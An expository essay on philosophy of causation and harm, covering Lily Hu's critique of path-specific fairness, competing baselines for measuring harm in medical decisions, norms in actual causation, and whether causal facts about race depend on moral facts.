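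In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Lily Hu argues that labelling causal paths as fair or unfair is the wrong way to think about discrimination. She imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at Pomona High School, where most students are Black. To remove the unfair effect of race, an analyst must compare him with a white counterpart, Greg. Greg might have the same grades at the same school, a 3.9 after an adjustment for the gap between Black and white students at that school, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby after an adjustment for the national gap. Both gaps are real, so the causal facts do not determine which Greg to use.

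More precise labels solve part of this problem. The national gap may include the effects of attending different schools, whereas the gap within Pomona does not. Choosing between them therefore partly means deciding whether the path from race through school to grades is unfair. After that decision, a statistician can say which adjustment removes the right effect, but can't decide whether Jamal should receive credit for having attended a worse school.

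Hu also suspects that the labels add nothing, because people will say the labels were right if they find a program's results fair, and change them otherwise. Hu would start with the kind of equality that a just procedure should bring about, and judge procedures by whether they achieve it. On this view, people can ask what elite schools like New York's Stuyvesant High School are for, and decide from that, without tracing any causal paths, whether it is unjust that Stuyvesant admits so few Black students.

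This is a serious risk when a company chooses its labels after seeing the results. But people who fix the labels in advance commit themselves to conclusions they may not like. If the company says referrals are fair because employees know who will work hard, it has to say the same in a branch where referrals favour group B. The separate figures can also change someone's mind about what to do. A reformer who assumed that prejudiced managers caused the whole gap would learn that retraining them would leave 9 of the 19 points in place.

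Defenders of the method can also say it makes value judgements visible. Silva describes these judgements as part of the input to a program, and a label on a path is easier to challenge than a judgement hidden in the choice of data. This answers the complaint that causal methods disguise moral choices as technical ones, but only partly answers Hu's deeper objection that people cannot label the paths from race without first deciding what race is.

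Suppose an applicant believes that exclusion from the networks that supply referrals is part of what it means to belong to group B. She would object to drawing any arrow from group to referral, because she thinks the two are not separate enough for an arrow to connect them. She could not record that objection on a form that only lets her mark each path as fair or unfair. The company would also have to state what it thinks membership of group B consists of, and let her dispute that before anyone labels a path.

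## Choosing the baseline against which harm is measured

Suppose a tribunal rules that the hiring company discriminated against the woman from group B who had no referral. If she asks for compensation, the tribunal must also decide how much the company harmed her. The answer depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which the tribunal compares what happened. She has lost a salary if the baseline is having the job, but only an afternoon if it is never having applied. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have studied the choice of baseline most closely in medicine.

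### Golf clubs and a late cannonball

On the most widely accepted definition, the *counterfactual comparative account*, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. If u measures how well off she is:

An act harms a person if u(what happened) < u(what would have happened otherwise)

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses two well-known problems for this account. In one, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although Batman seems only to have failed to do him a favour. In the other, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. By the same reasoning,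 a murderer could escape blame if an accomplice would have killed the victim anyway.

The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from such cases that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that clearer ideas should replace it. But the two cases pose different problems. In the cannonball case, an event causes a death that would have happened anyway, so we need a better theory of causation to handle it. The golf clubs case depends on what Robin could expect from Batman, which no theory of causation can settle by itself.

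### A default level of wellbeing

Beckers and colleagues deal with the golf clubs by adding a *default utility* d, a level of wellbeing that a person must fall below before anything counts as harming them. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome o leaves the person below the default: u(o) < d.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than a better outcome o′: u(o) < u(o′).

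Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so the default is his wellbeing without them, and he has not fallen below it. If he had been Batman's caddy for years and received new clubs every season, the default could include a set of clubs, in which case Batman would have harmed him by keeping them.

The second condition deals with the cannonball because it uses a broader test of causation than the but-for test. The broader test lets an analyst remove an event while holding some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, who was already dead. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

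The default can depend on where people live. In the United States, waiters rely on tips and almost always get them, so Beckers and colleagues think a customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the same customer does no harm, even though the causal structure and the money are the same.

The caddy's default comes from past practice and the waiter's from a social convention. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain, and people disagree about the default on moral grounds. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default, which they regard as a strength because it lets people state exactly what they disagree about. Surveys can show how often customers tip, but a waiter in a country without tipping could still argue that customers owe him a tip.

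Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), turn the definition into a number:

Harm = min(d, u(o′)) − u(o), or 0 if that is negative

If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest of the results. One of their examples concerns a doctor choosing between medication and surgery. Medication keeps the patient stable without curing her, which is worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Surgery usually cures her but sometimes kills her. Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, the expected harms are:

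Medication: 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, since surgery would have cured 90% of patients

Surgery: 0.1 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.05, since the 10% who die would have been stable on medication

If the default is being stable on medication, a patient who takes the medication has not fallen below it:

| Default | Expected harm of medication | Expected harm of surgery | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health (1) | 0.45 | 0.05 | Surgery |
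| Stable on medication (0.5) | 0 | 0.05 | Medication |

(Beckers and colleagues print 0.5 and the full risk of death, here 0.1, for the first row. Those figures compare each outcome with the default alone, but the verdicts are the same.)

Changing the default reverses the verdict, even though the probabilities and the values of the outcomes stay the same. Beckers and colleagues suggest full health as the default for a patient who finds anything less unacceptable, and 0.5 for one who has long been used to the medication. A doctor can ask the patient which description fits her. But a patient who has got used to being ill may still deserve the chance of a cure, so her answer doesn't settle whether the doctor should judge surgery against what she has learned to live with.

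The default matters even more when one person's life is weighed against others'. Suppose a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Beckers and colleagues choose defaults under which killing the passer-by harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. If the default for each patient were survival, then under their definition leaving him alone would harm five people and killing him would harm only one. Reaching the acceptable verdict therefore depends on a moral view about what the patients can claim from a stranger.

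Some disputes about harm are more factual. A self-driving car swerves into a fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him much more badly. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm but not as *strict harm*, which requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, since he could have steered around the obstacle. Adding that option to the model makes the injury a strict harm. The collision was eight seconds away and the manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to react, so tests of drivers' reactions would bear directly on Bob's claim.

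### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action instead of a default level of wellbeing. They define the harm of an act as how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action. This handles the golf clubs case in much the same way, since the default is that nobody gives Bob any clubs, unless he has already paid for them and the person keeping them is the shop's clerk.

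Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but the researchers say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without treatment.

To calculate the difference, they assume that three independent traits determine what happens to each patient. Half of patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. With no treatment as the baseline:

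Harm of Treatment 1 = 0, because the patients who die are not robust and would have died anyway

Harm of Treatment 2 = 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, the share of patients who are allergic but robust

The difference disappears if each treatment is the baseline for the other. Treatment 1 fails the 20% of patients who are resistant and not robust, and Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them. Treatment 2 kills the 20% who are allergic, and Treatment 1 would have saved 80% of them:

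Harm of Treatment 1 compared with Treatment 2 = 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16

Harm of Treatment 2 compared with Treatment 1 = 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16

The same model gives the harm of every option against every baseline, counted as deaths per 100 patients that would not have happened under the baseline:

| What the doctor does | Baseline: no treatment | Baseline: Treatment 1 | Baseline: Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
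| Gives no treatment | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Gives Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Gives Treatment 2 | 10 | 16 | 0 |

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to whoever asks the question, but they suggest which one fits some common situations. Researchers who study the risks of a drug usually compare it with a placebo, so the baseline is no treatment. If clinical guidelines require Treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the baseline is Treatment 1, and the harm is 30 deaths per 100 patients. If a passing stranger gives nothing, the baseline is no treatment and there is no harm. Both did the same thing with the same results, so the difference in harm comes from the doctor's duty. The baseline depends on research convention in the first case and on professional or moral obligation in the others.

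Beckers and colleagues dislike using no treatment as the baseline, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. Their definition compares each treatment with all the alternatives at once and takes recovery as the default. It gives a harm of 16 deaths per 100 for Treatment 1 and 20 for Treatment 2. All 20 deaths under Treatment 2 count because the drug kills those patients before the disease can, much as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could.

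Richens and colleagues reply that a baseline is only a point of comparison, so treating nobody is not necessarily right just because it causes zero harm. They would also weigh harm against benefit. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 2 saves 40 of every 100 patients and kills 10. A doctor would therefore prefer it to doing nothing unless she gave each death she caused more than four times the weight of each life she saved.

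They raise their own objection to default utilities. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs, as she is entitled to, and Eve robs Bob, but would have left him alone if he had been holding a club. Eve has clearly harmed Bob, so the default must be higher than his wellbeing after the robbery. But Bob would also have escaped the robbery if Alice had given him a club, so the definition implies that Alice harmed him too. A single default level of wellbeing for Bob cannot reflect that Eve had a duty to leave him alone while Alice had no duty to give him anything.

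A default action does not deal with backup causes. For those, Richens and colleagues measure harm along selected causal paths, which requires another judgement. In one story, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars just before Eve can steal both. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The same equations describe both stories, and in both Bob ends up better off than he would have been without Alice. Richens and colleagues count a harm in the first story by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve. They include that effect in the second because Alice fired to stop the torture. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths gives the modeller too much freedom to produce the desired verdict.

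### Whether to give extra weight to deaths that treatment causes

Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Scott Mueller want doctors to consider individual harms and benefits as well as average results. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, summarise the proposal and reject it. For a treatment that patients either recover from or do not, Mueller and Pearl define:

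Probability of benefit = P(recovers if treated, would not recover untreated)

Probability of harm = P(does not recover if treated, would recover untreated)

According to Beckers and colleagues, Mueller and Pearl interpret the medical principle "first do no harm" as giving harm more weight than benefit. They state no explicit rule, but their approach suggests taking no treatment as the baseline and treating a patient only if the probability of benefit exceeds the probability of harm multiplied by some number, which is 1 for someone who weighs the two equally.

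A trial usually can't measure these probabilities, because no patient is both treated and untreated. In an example from Dawid and Senn, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. The treatment might help 28% and harm nobody, or it might help 49% and harm 21%, if everyone who would recover without treatment fails to recover with it. The trial results are consistent with both possibilities and everything in between. Mueller and Pearl show that adding records of what patients or their doctors chose outside the trial can narrow the range, but Dawid and Senn doubt that the necessary assumptions will hold in practice.

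The two treatments with 80% survival raise the same problem. Trials comparing each with no treatment would produce identical results, showing only that each treatment harms between 0% and 20% of patients. Richens and colleagues can distinguish the treatments because they assume they know how each one works.

Dawid and Senn's main objection is ethical. In their example, treating everyone gives 49 recoveries per 100 patients, the most that any policy can achieve without more information about who will respond. If the harm is at the top of its range and a doctor counts it three times as heavily as benefit, she compares a benefit of 49 with a weighted harm of 3 × 21 = 63. She therefore withholds the treatment, and only 21 patients recover. Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) likewise warns that, when the outcome is death,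 more people will generally die under the best counterfactual policy than under one based on average results.

A defender could reply that a doctor has a special responsibility not to kill, even to save more people. But the patients have little reason to want this protection, since none knows in advance whether treatment will help or harm her, and each is more than twice as likely to recover if treated.

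The objection does not apply when two options save equally many people, as when a doctor chooses Treatment 1 over Treatment 2 to avoid killing robust patients. Even when avoiding harm reduces the benefit, the reduction can be small. Richens and colleagues modelled the response to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia and related disorders, with a dose of zero as the baseline. They found that lowering the dose from the one with the greatest average effect could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the improvement in symptoms by only 2%. That estimate depends on assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trials behind it could not check directly.

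Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, play down the dispute. They argue that counterfactual and *interventionist* analyses, which use only what experiments can measure, always agree about harm, so supporters of either will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. It is easy to see why when harm and benefit have equal weight, because their difference is the average effect:

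Probability of benefit − probability of harm = recovery rate if treated − recovery rate if untreated

In Dawid and Senn's example, the average treatment effect is 28 percentage points, whether the treatment harms nobody or 21% of patients. Once a doctor gives harm extra weight, deciding by the average effect alone can lead to a different treatment than also counting the patients harmed. How much extra weight harm deserves is a moral question.

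Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments two at a time can also lead in a circle. They imagine three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made her ill. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from worst to best:

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent infection (4) | 3.5 |
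| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose a hospital treats the current standard of care as its baseline and switches whenever a new option is at least as likely to help a patient as to harm her. It starts with no treatment. Strong antibiotics would leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off, so it switches to them. Weak antibiotics would leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off than strong ones, so it switches again. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would be better off with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the hospital returns to no treatment.

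The circle arises because the hospital changes its baseline at each step and counts only how many patients do better, not by how much. It could avoid this by keeping no treatment as the baseline throughout, but it would need a reason to prefer that baseline to the treatment its doctors usually give. Sawant and Stensrud favour comparing average utilities, which always gives a consistent ranking but requires deciding how bad each outcome is. If death scored −10 instead of 1, the average for no treatment would fall to about 1.7, while the other two would stay at 3.5. Those scores could be guided by a patient's preferences but not by infection records.

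### Professor Smith and the pens

In the theories of harm, norms determine what an outcome is compared with. Experiments suggest that people also use norms when they decide what caused it. In a 2008 study, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told participants about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take them, despite her repeated reminders. One Monday, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

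Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Those who read that Professor Smith caused the problem gave an average rating of 5.2. Those who read that the assistant caused it tended to disagree. Yet the problem depended equally on both, since there would have been a pen left if either had not taken one.

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue that this selectiveness is useful. They distinguish *causal structure*, which covers everything that would have changed the outcome, from *actual causation*, the judgement that a particular event caused it. A student who fails a test would have avoided the bad grade if a lion had eaten her teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Both may be true, but only the second helps her do better next time. They argue that norms direct people to the alternatives worth considering, and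 so to suitable places to intervene. It makes more sense to stop the professor from breaking a rule than to stop the assistant from doing something the rule allows.

They offer this to explain why people find the idea of a cause useful, not to define causation. Christopher Hitchcock and Joseph Halpern, who later worked on harm with Beckers and Chockler, went further and put defaults into the formal definition. Their models rank possible situations by how normal they are. An event counts as a cause only if the outcome would have been different in some situation at least as normal as the actual one. In a graded version, an event is a better cause if the alternative that shows its influence is more normal.

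In the pen story, if only the assistant takes a pen, nobody breaks the department's rule, so that alternative is more normal than what happened. If only the professor takes one, the rule is still broken and the assistant also gives up a permitted pen. The professor is therefore the cause, or at least a better cause than the assistant. This result depends on ranking situations by the department's rule. If the model ranked them by frequency, neither person would count as a cause under the strict test, because it would be unusual for either to refrain from taking a pen.

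These models could also help with Richens and colleagues' objection about Alice and Eve. It would be more normal for Eve to leave Bob alone than for Alice to surprise him with golf clubs, so the robbery is a better cause of Bob's loss than the missing gift. Beckers and colleagues say that most of their account works with other definitions of causation, so they could use the one in these models. Norms would then affect a judgement of harm twice, first in deciding who caused the outcome and then in setting the default.

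The experiments may show less about causation than this suggests. Participants who say that the professor "caused the problem" may mean only that he is to blame. In "Demoralizing Causation" (2014), David Danks, David Rose and Edouard Machery argued that researchers had drawn sweeping conclusions from one narrow kind of causal judgement, and reported other kinds that moral considerations did not seem to influence. If people can learn what produces what without relying on norms, the answers about Professor Smith may reflect how people assign responsibility in stories.

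Blame probably does not explain all of the results. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, notes that the effect also appears in studies that avoid loaded phrases such as "the problem", and with norms about what is statistically usual or how something ought to function. People do not blame a malfunctioning machine part in the way they blame a professor.

McDonald accepts that norms influence people's judgements but denies that this supports a normative theory of causation. On McDonald's view, whether one event causes another is relative to a range of alternatives. If the assistant takes a pen in any case and the professor might not, the professor's act causes the shortage. If the professor takes one in any case and the assistant might not, the assistant's act causes it. Both relations hold whatever anyone thinks of the department's rule, which only leads people to pay attention to the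 first. (Whether causal structure also depends on values is a separate question.)

Hitchcock and Knobe could answer that a concept of actual causation is useful to people only if it selects among causes. McDonald replies that people may have the concept for another reason. Children learn about causes partly from single episodes, by noticing which things touch and which event comes first. A concept that began this way need not contain norms, even if adults later apply it with norms in mind.

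Harm could be relative in the same way. Under the assumptions about the three traits, if 100 patients receive Treatment 2, it kills 10 who would have lived with no treatment and 16 who would have lived with Treatment 1. Both figures are correct regardless of the clinical guidelines. If a family sues after an allergic patient dies, the court may use the guidelines to determine which comparison the law requires. Deciding whether the guidelines set a high enough standard for doctors would take moral argument as well as survival rates.

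## Whether causal facts themselves depend on values

Professor Smith and the assistant each made a difference to whether the receptionist had a pen. If norms only draw people's attention to the professor, they don't change the causal facts. But values might also help determine the causal facts that people select from. If so, an analyst who knew everything about a company's hiring except what is just could still not know what caused what.

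Most philosophers regard causal relations as natural relations with nothing moral in them. Whether a spark ignites a gas, for example, does not depend on whether it ought to. Hu's *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, challenges this view by arguing that, for social categories such as race and sex, the causal order depends on moral and political facts.

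### What belongs to race and what accompanies it

The argument centres on a puzzle about how audit studies isolate race. The following steps reconstruct it, filling in the middle from Hu's other work:

1. An experiment measures the effect of race only if it changes what belongs to a difference in race and keeps everything else that matters the same.
2. So a researcher has to distinguish what belongs to race from what merely accompanies it.
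3. In an unequal society, names, schools, neighbourhoods and family income all go together with race, so correlations cannot supply the distinction.
4. A theory of what race is supplies it. Race is a social position, and moral and political facts help make it the position it is.
5. So moral and political facts help determine whether a difference in callbacks is an effect of race.
6. Whether one thing is an effect of another is a causal fact. Some causal facts therefore depend on moral and political facts.

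In the imagined experiment with résumés that stated the parents' occupations, the effect of race is 3.2 points if the assumption that a Black applicant comes from a poor family is part of race, and 2 points if the assumption only accompanies race. If the reconstructed argument is right, a moral or political fact helps determine which figure is correct.

In the abstract of *Racial difference and difference-making*, a 2026 talk at UMass, Hu describes a tension between two widely accepted ideas. Most scholars now define race partly by the inequalities that go with it, but on the leading accounts of causation, a cause makes a difference when conditions are "otherwise equal". Making two people equal in everything except race would remove the inequalities that help define race. According to Bay Area Science's notice of a 2025 talk on the same theme, Hu wants to resolve this tension without giving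 up causal research on race.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. A sociologist can describe a social position without judging it, by recording who owns what, who lives where and whom employers trust. If that description were enough to separate race from the things that accompany it, the distinction would depend only on ordinary social facts, and the fifth step would not follow.

Such a description seems to include too much, which supports Hu's position. Slavery and segregation help explain why Black Americans have less wealth on average, but also why many belong to historically Black churches and why some surnames are common among them. An experimenter can't tell from this shared history which of these should be varied.

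Perhaps nothing settles the matter, though. There is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, and nobody expects morality to supply one. Hu needs a reason to think that moral facts settle the matter here. One possible reason is that researchers study race because they care about injustice, so the category should include whatever contributes to it. That may be a good reason to define race that way, but choosing a definition to suit a purpose seems closer to choosing a question than to discovering that a causal fact depends on a moral one.

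### Facts about justice and opinions about justice

Nobody disputes that norms have effects. Drivers in Britain keep left because the law requires it, and an anthropologist could record the rule and its effects without approving of it. An employer's belief that Black applicants deserve less is the same kind of cause. But Hu's title refers to normative facts, which suggests that causal facts depend on what is actually just, not only on what people believe is just.

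Suppose two analysts disagree about the effect of race because they disagree about justice. If the effect depends on each analyst's own opinions about justice, both can be right by their own standards. If it depends on facts about justice, at most one of them is right, and the other's moral mistake has led to a causal one. Either way, they could not both endorse a report that gave a single figure for the effect.

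No experiment could directly test whether facts about justice have this role. Philosophers generally accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so a researcher cannot change what is just, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the effect of race changes. The case for Hu's conclusion must instead be that it explains something other accounts cannot, such as why the choice between 3.2 and 2 might have a right answer.

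### One case, several models

Hu's *Making models up* (2025) discusses a more general problem with causal models, which affects judgements of actual causation like the one about Professor Smith. Hu observes that nearly every theory of actual causation that uses causal models gives different verdicts on the same case depending on which model of it philosophers use.

The simplest theory of causation applies the but-for test. Suppose an employer rejects Lakisha and would also have rejected her if her name had been Ebony, but would have called her if it had been Emily. Her name caused the rejection if the variable for it has the values "Lakisha" and "Emily", but not if the values are "Lakisha" and "Ebony". Both models correctly describe what the employer would have done.

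In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock ask what makes a model appropriate. They accept that the choice of variables and their values can greatly affect the verdict, and they call such choices "to some extent, subjective". Hu describes how such worries have led philosophers to look for a general theory of which models are *apt*, or suitable for judging a case.

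Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer propose leaving out of a causal model any possibility that we are unwilling to take seriously. Suppose some flowers die because nobody waters them. The gardener could have saved them, and so could the Queen of England. In a model that includes both people, the Queen's inaction is a cause of the flowers' death. Blanchard and Schaffer would leave her out because nobody expects her to water the flowers.

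Fischer points out in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* that someone who held the odd belief that watering is the Queen's job, and that the gardener should keep away, would leave out the gardener instead of the Queen. The choice of variables would then depend on a judgement about who ought to water the flowers, and nobody could see that judgement by looking at the diagram.

These cases support the strong claim only with two further assumptions. One is that a plain statement like "her name caused the rejection" is true or false without any mention of alternatives. The other is that no value-free rule can pick out the apt models. Without the first assumption, it is enough to say that her name made a difference compared with Emily but not compared with Ebony.

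### Values in the background of the energy debate

Statham examines how values affect the choice of variables in a political dispute. The website ProCon.org had collected 19 arguments for and 18 against the view that alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels. Statham represents the two sides' reasoning as causal diagrams and finds that the sides differ in what they treat as variable. People put the things they think society might properly change in the foreground and hold other things fixed in the *background*.

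Government subsidies are one example. Suppose renewable electricity costs 12 cents a unit and electricity from fossil fuels costs 10. Somebody who approves of subsidies treats them as a variable and concludes that renewables could compete, since a subsidy of 3 cents would bring their price down to 9. Somebody who thinks governments should never subsidise energy holds the subsidy at zero and concludes that renewables cannot compete. But both could accept the same equation:

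Price of renewable electricity = 12 − subsidy

They could draw one larger diagram that includes subsidies and agree about the price at every level of subsidy. Their values led one to ask what could happen with subsidies and the other to ask what could happen without them. Statham's case therefore supports the mildest of the three claims about values. It does not show that values decide between diagrams when the evidence fits several, because the two smaller diagrams are compatible parts of the larger one.

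It also does not show that values determine causal facts. Statham says that normative commitments affect people's *understanding* of the causal structure, and treats the choice of a model as a question of method, not of the metaphysics of causation.

Facts also limit which variables an analyst may hold fixed. Suppose rain raises a river and the river floods a town. An analyst who holds the river's level fixed will find that rain makes no difference to the flood. Statham therefore requires that a background variable be allowed to vary if it lies on a path between foreground variables.

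A larger diagram would not end every dispute about energy. Its variables would include environmental and health costs, which Statham doubts can be measured in a value-neutral way. Two people could agree about how many cases of asthma a power station causes and how many birds a wind farm kills, and still disagree about the total cost.

Statham also considers more extreme disagreements, in which people want society to have a different causal structure. Some want a *conserver economy*, which would use far fewer resources and in which employment and living standards might no longer depend on energy in the same way. If enough people acted on that wish, their values would help create the new structure. Similarly, an architect's taste affects where the pipes in a house run, but once they are installed, it doesn't affect what happens when someone opens a tap.

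### Causes relative to a range of possibilities

Causal claims could depend on something besides the cause and the effect without depending on values. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, discusses Kenny, a hiker who drops a lit match on dry kindling and starts a forest fire. Let X be 1 if the match is lit and 0 if it is dead, let Y be 1 if the kindling is dry and 0 if it is wet, and let Z be 1 if a fire starts. Then:

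Z = min(X, Y)

The fire starts only if X and Y are both 1. Changing either to 0 would have prevented it, so on the but-for test both the match and the dryness of the kindling caused the fire.

A model must be accurate before anyone can trust its results. On the usual view, the values of each variable must exclude one another and cover all the alternatives, different variables must stand for distinct things, and the equations must be true of the case. McDonald argues that these conditions are not enough, because the same model can be accurate relative to one set of possibilities and inaccurate relative to another. For example, an equation implying that wet kindling would not have burned is true if only rain could have made the kindling wet, but false if another camper might have soaked it in petrol.

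McDonald calls a specification of whether and how things could have gone differently a *modal profile*. Causation then becomes a relation between a cause, an effect and a modal profile. Saying that an event is a cause if at least one apt model makes it a cause does not avoid this relativity, because an apt model has to be accurate, and McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that accuracy is itself relative to a space of possibilities.

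A fact can be relative without being subjective. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, whatever anyone prefers. Similarly, the gap in callbacks is 3.2 points relative to possibilities in which an employer's assumptions about the applicant's family change along with the name, and 2 points relative to possibilities in which the résumé states the parents' occupations. More data could not show which figure is *the* effect of race, any more than better instruments could show whether the passenger is really moving. This explains, without appealing to moral facts, why the two analysts can still disagree when they have all the evidence.

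A drawback of relativism is that "her race caused the rejection" is incomplete until someone supplies a modal profile. In conversation, people usually supply one without noticing, and their values may well guide which one they supply.

It also leaves part of Hu's puzzle unsolved. Different variables must stand for distinct things, so an analyst who wants separate variables for race and assumed family background must first show that the two are distinct. A modal profile specifies how things could have varied, but not what race consists of.

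### People who share a diagram

Some people seem to agree about the whole causal structure and still disagree about causes. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock that Fischer discusses, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. The neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if they die:

D = 1 if H = 1 and W = 0, and otherwise 0

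The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that failing to do something is never a cause, so only the weather killed the flowers. David Lewis counted the neighbour's failure as a cause too. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that both sides accept the equation but treat different situations as normal.

Fischer doubts that this describes the two sides correctly. Moore is unlikely to think that inaction is generally more normal than action, since living people normally breathe. And somebody who refused to take the neighbour's watering seriously as a possibility might leave it out of their diagram, and the two sides would then have different diagrams.

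Fischer's own proposal concerns how people *should* represent their disagreement. They should put every disputed variable into a common diagram, and then each side should mark which values it regards as the defaults. The main example is a dispute over ships that rescued migrants in the central Mediterranean. Frontex, the European border agency, reported that rescue missions near Libya had unintentionally encouraged smugglers to organise more dangerous crossings, and connected this with a rise in deaths from 2015 to 2016. Fischer represents the reasoning with two paths:

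rescue missions → number and danger of crossings → more deaths

rescue missions → fewer deaths

Forensic Oceanography, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, challenged the first arrow by pointing to other influences on the crossings, including the supply of seaworthy boats and the involvement of Libyan militias and the Libyan coast guard.

Whether rescue missions reduce or increase deaths can depend on that arrow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the missions reduce the risk of dying on a crossing from 4% to 2%, while attempted crossings rise from 100,000 to 220,000. Deaths then rise from 4,000 to 4,400. If the missions caused all the extra crossings, they led to 400 more deaths. If people would have made those crossings anyway, 8,800 would have died without the missions, so the missions saved 4,400 lives. Which of these is true is a factual question, but it is hard to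 answer because nobody could run the experiment.

The two organisations also differ about what is normal. Forensic Oceanography treats rescue at sea as the default. On its account, European governments withdrew from rescue at the end of 2014, and charities sent ships to fill the gap. Frontex instead treats the charities' ships as a new factor that needs explaining. Even if both accepted the figure of 400 extra deaths, someone who rules out abandoning people at sea might name the smugglers, or the lack of safe routes into Europe, as the cause.

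Fischer argues that a shared diagram keeps these disagreements separate. If one side leaves a variable out, others can't tell whether that side thinks the variable makes no difference or thinks nobody should change it. Fischer accepts that norms still affect which variables people include, but thinks larger diagrams depend on norms less than a bare statement of "the cause" does.

People who explain inequality also have to select among causes. In the abstract of a talk, *Responsibility, Causality, and Social Inequality*, the philosopher Robin Zheng cites evidence that people's choice of explanation is influenced by their experiences, interests and values, which differ with social position. In Zheng's view this is not only bias, because in at least some kinds of causal explanation, choosing a cause inherently depends on what people expect to be normal and what they think someone can control.

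If the hiring company ignored referrals and hired everyone at its current rates for applicants without one, it would hire 20% of group A and 10% of group B, reducing the gap from 19 points to 10. The mentoring scheme that gave group B as many referrals as group A would reduce the gap by the same amount. A manager who regards referrals as an ordinary part of business will attribute those 9 points to applicants' lack of contacts. An applicant who regards referrals as a privilege will blame the company's reliance on them. They select different causes from the same causal structure, so their disagreement doesn't support the claim that the structure itself depends on values.

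Fischer's remedy works here because contacts and hiring rules can go in one diagram. If assumptions about class partly constitute race, the remedy does not work for race, because no single diagram can contain both. Mossé and colleagues offer a substitute. An analyst who uses their two models has to state in the alignment what makes up race, and others can challenge that statement on empirical or moral grounds. Two analysts could then agree that the effect is 3.2 points under one alignment and 2 points under the other, but disagree about which alignment is correct.

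### Categories that are partly moral

Sometimes several diagrams fit the evidence only because people don't know enough. Records of trade certificates, for example, would have settled whether the company's managers were responding to group or to qualifications, and nothing suggests that the answer depended on anyone's values without them. But ignorance does not explain the disagreement over the résumés, because the two analysts could know every employer's thoughts and still report different effects of race.

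Hu's critics can instead argue that morality enters through how we classify a cause. A killing counts as murder only if it was unjustified. If a killing frightens a neighbourhood, whether a *murder* frightened it depends on a moral fact, but the killing frightened people either way. Similarly, changing the names on résumés lowered callbacks whatever justice requires, and morality affects only whether to call the result an effect of race.

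Hu's conclusion concerns social categories such as race and sex, so it doesn't imply that causal facts in chemistry depend on values. In this reply, the critic agrees with Hu that statements about the effects of race can depend on morality. Hu and the critic disagree about whether this dependence reveals something about causation or only about a word.

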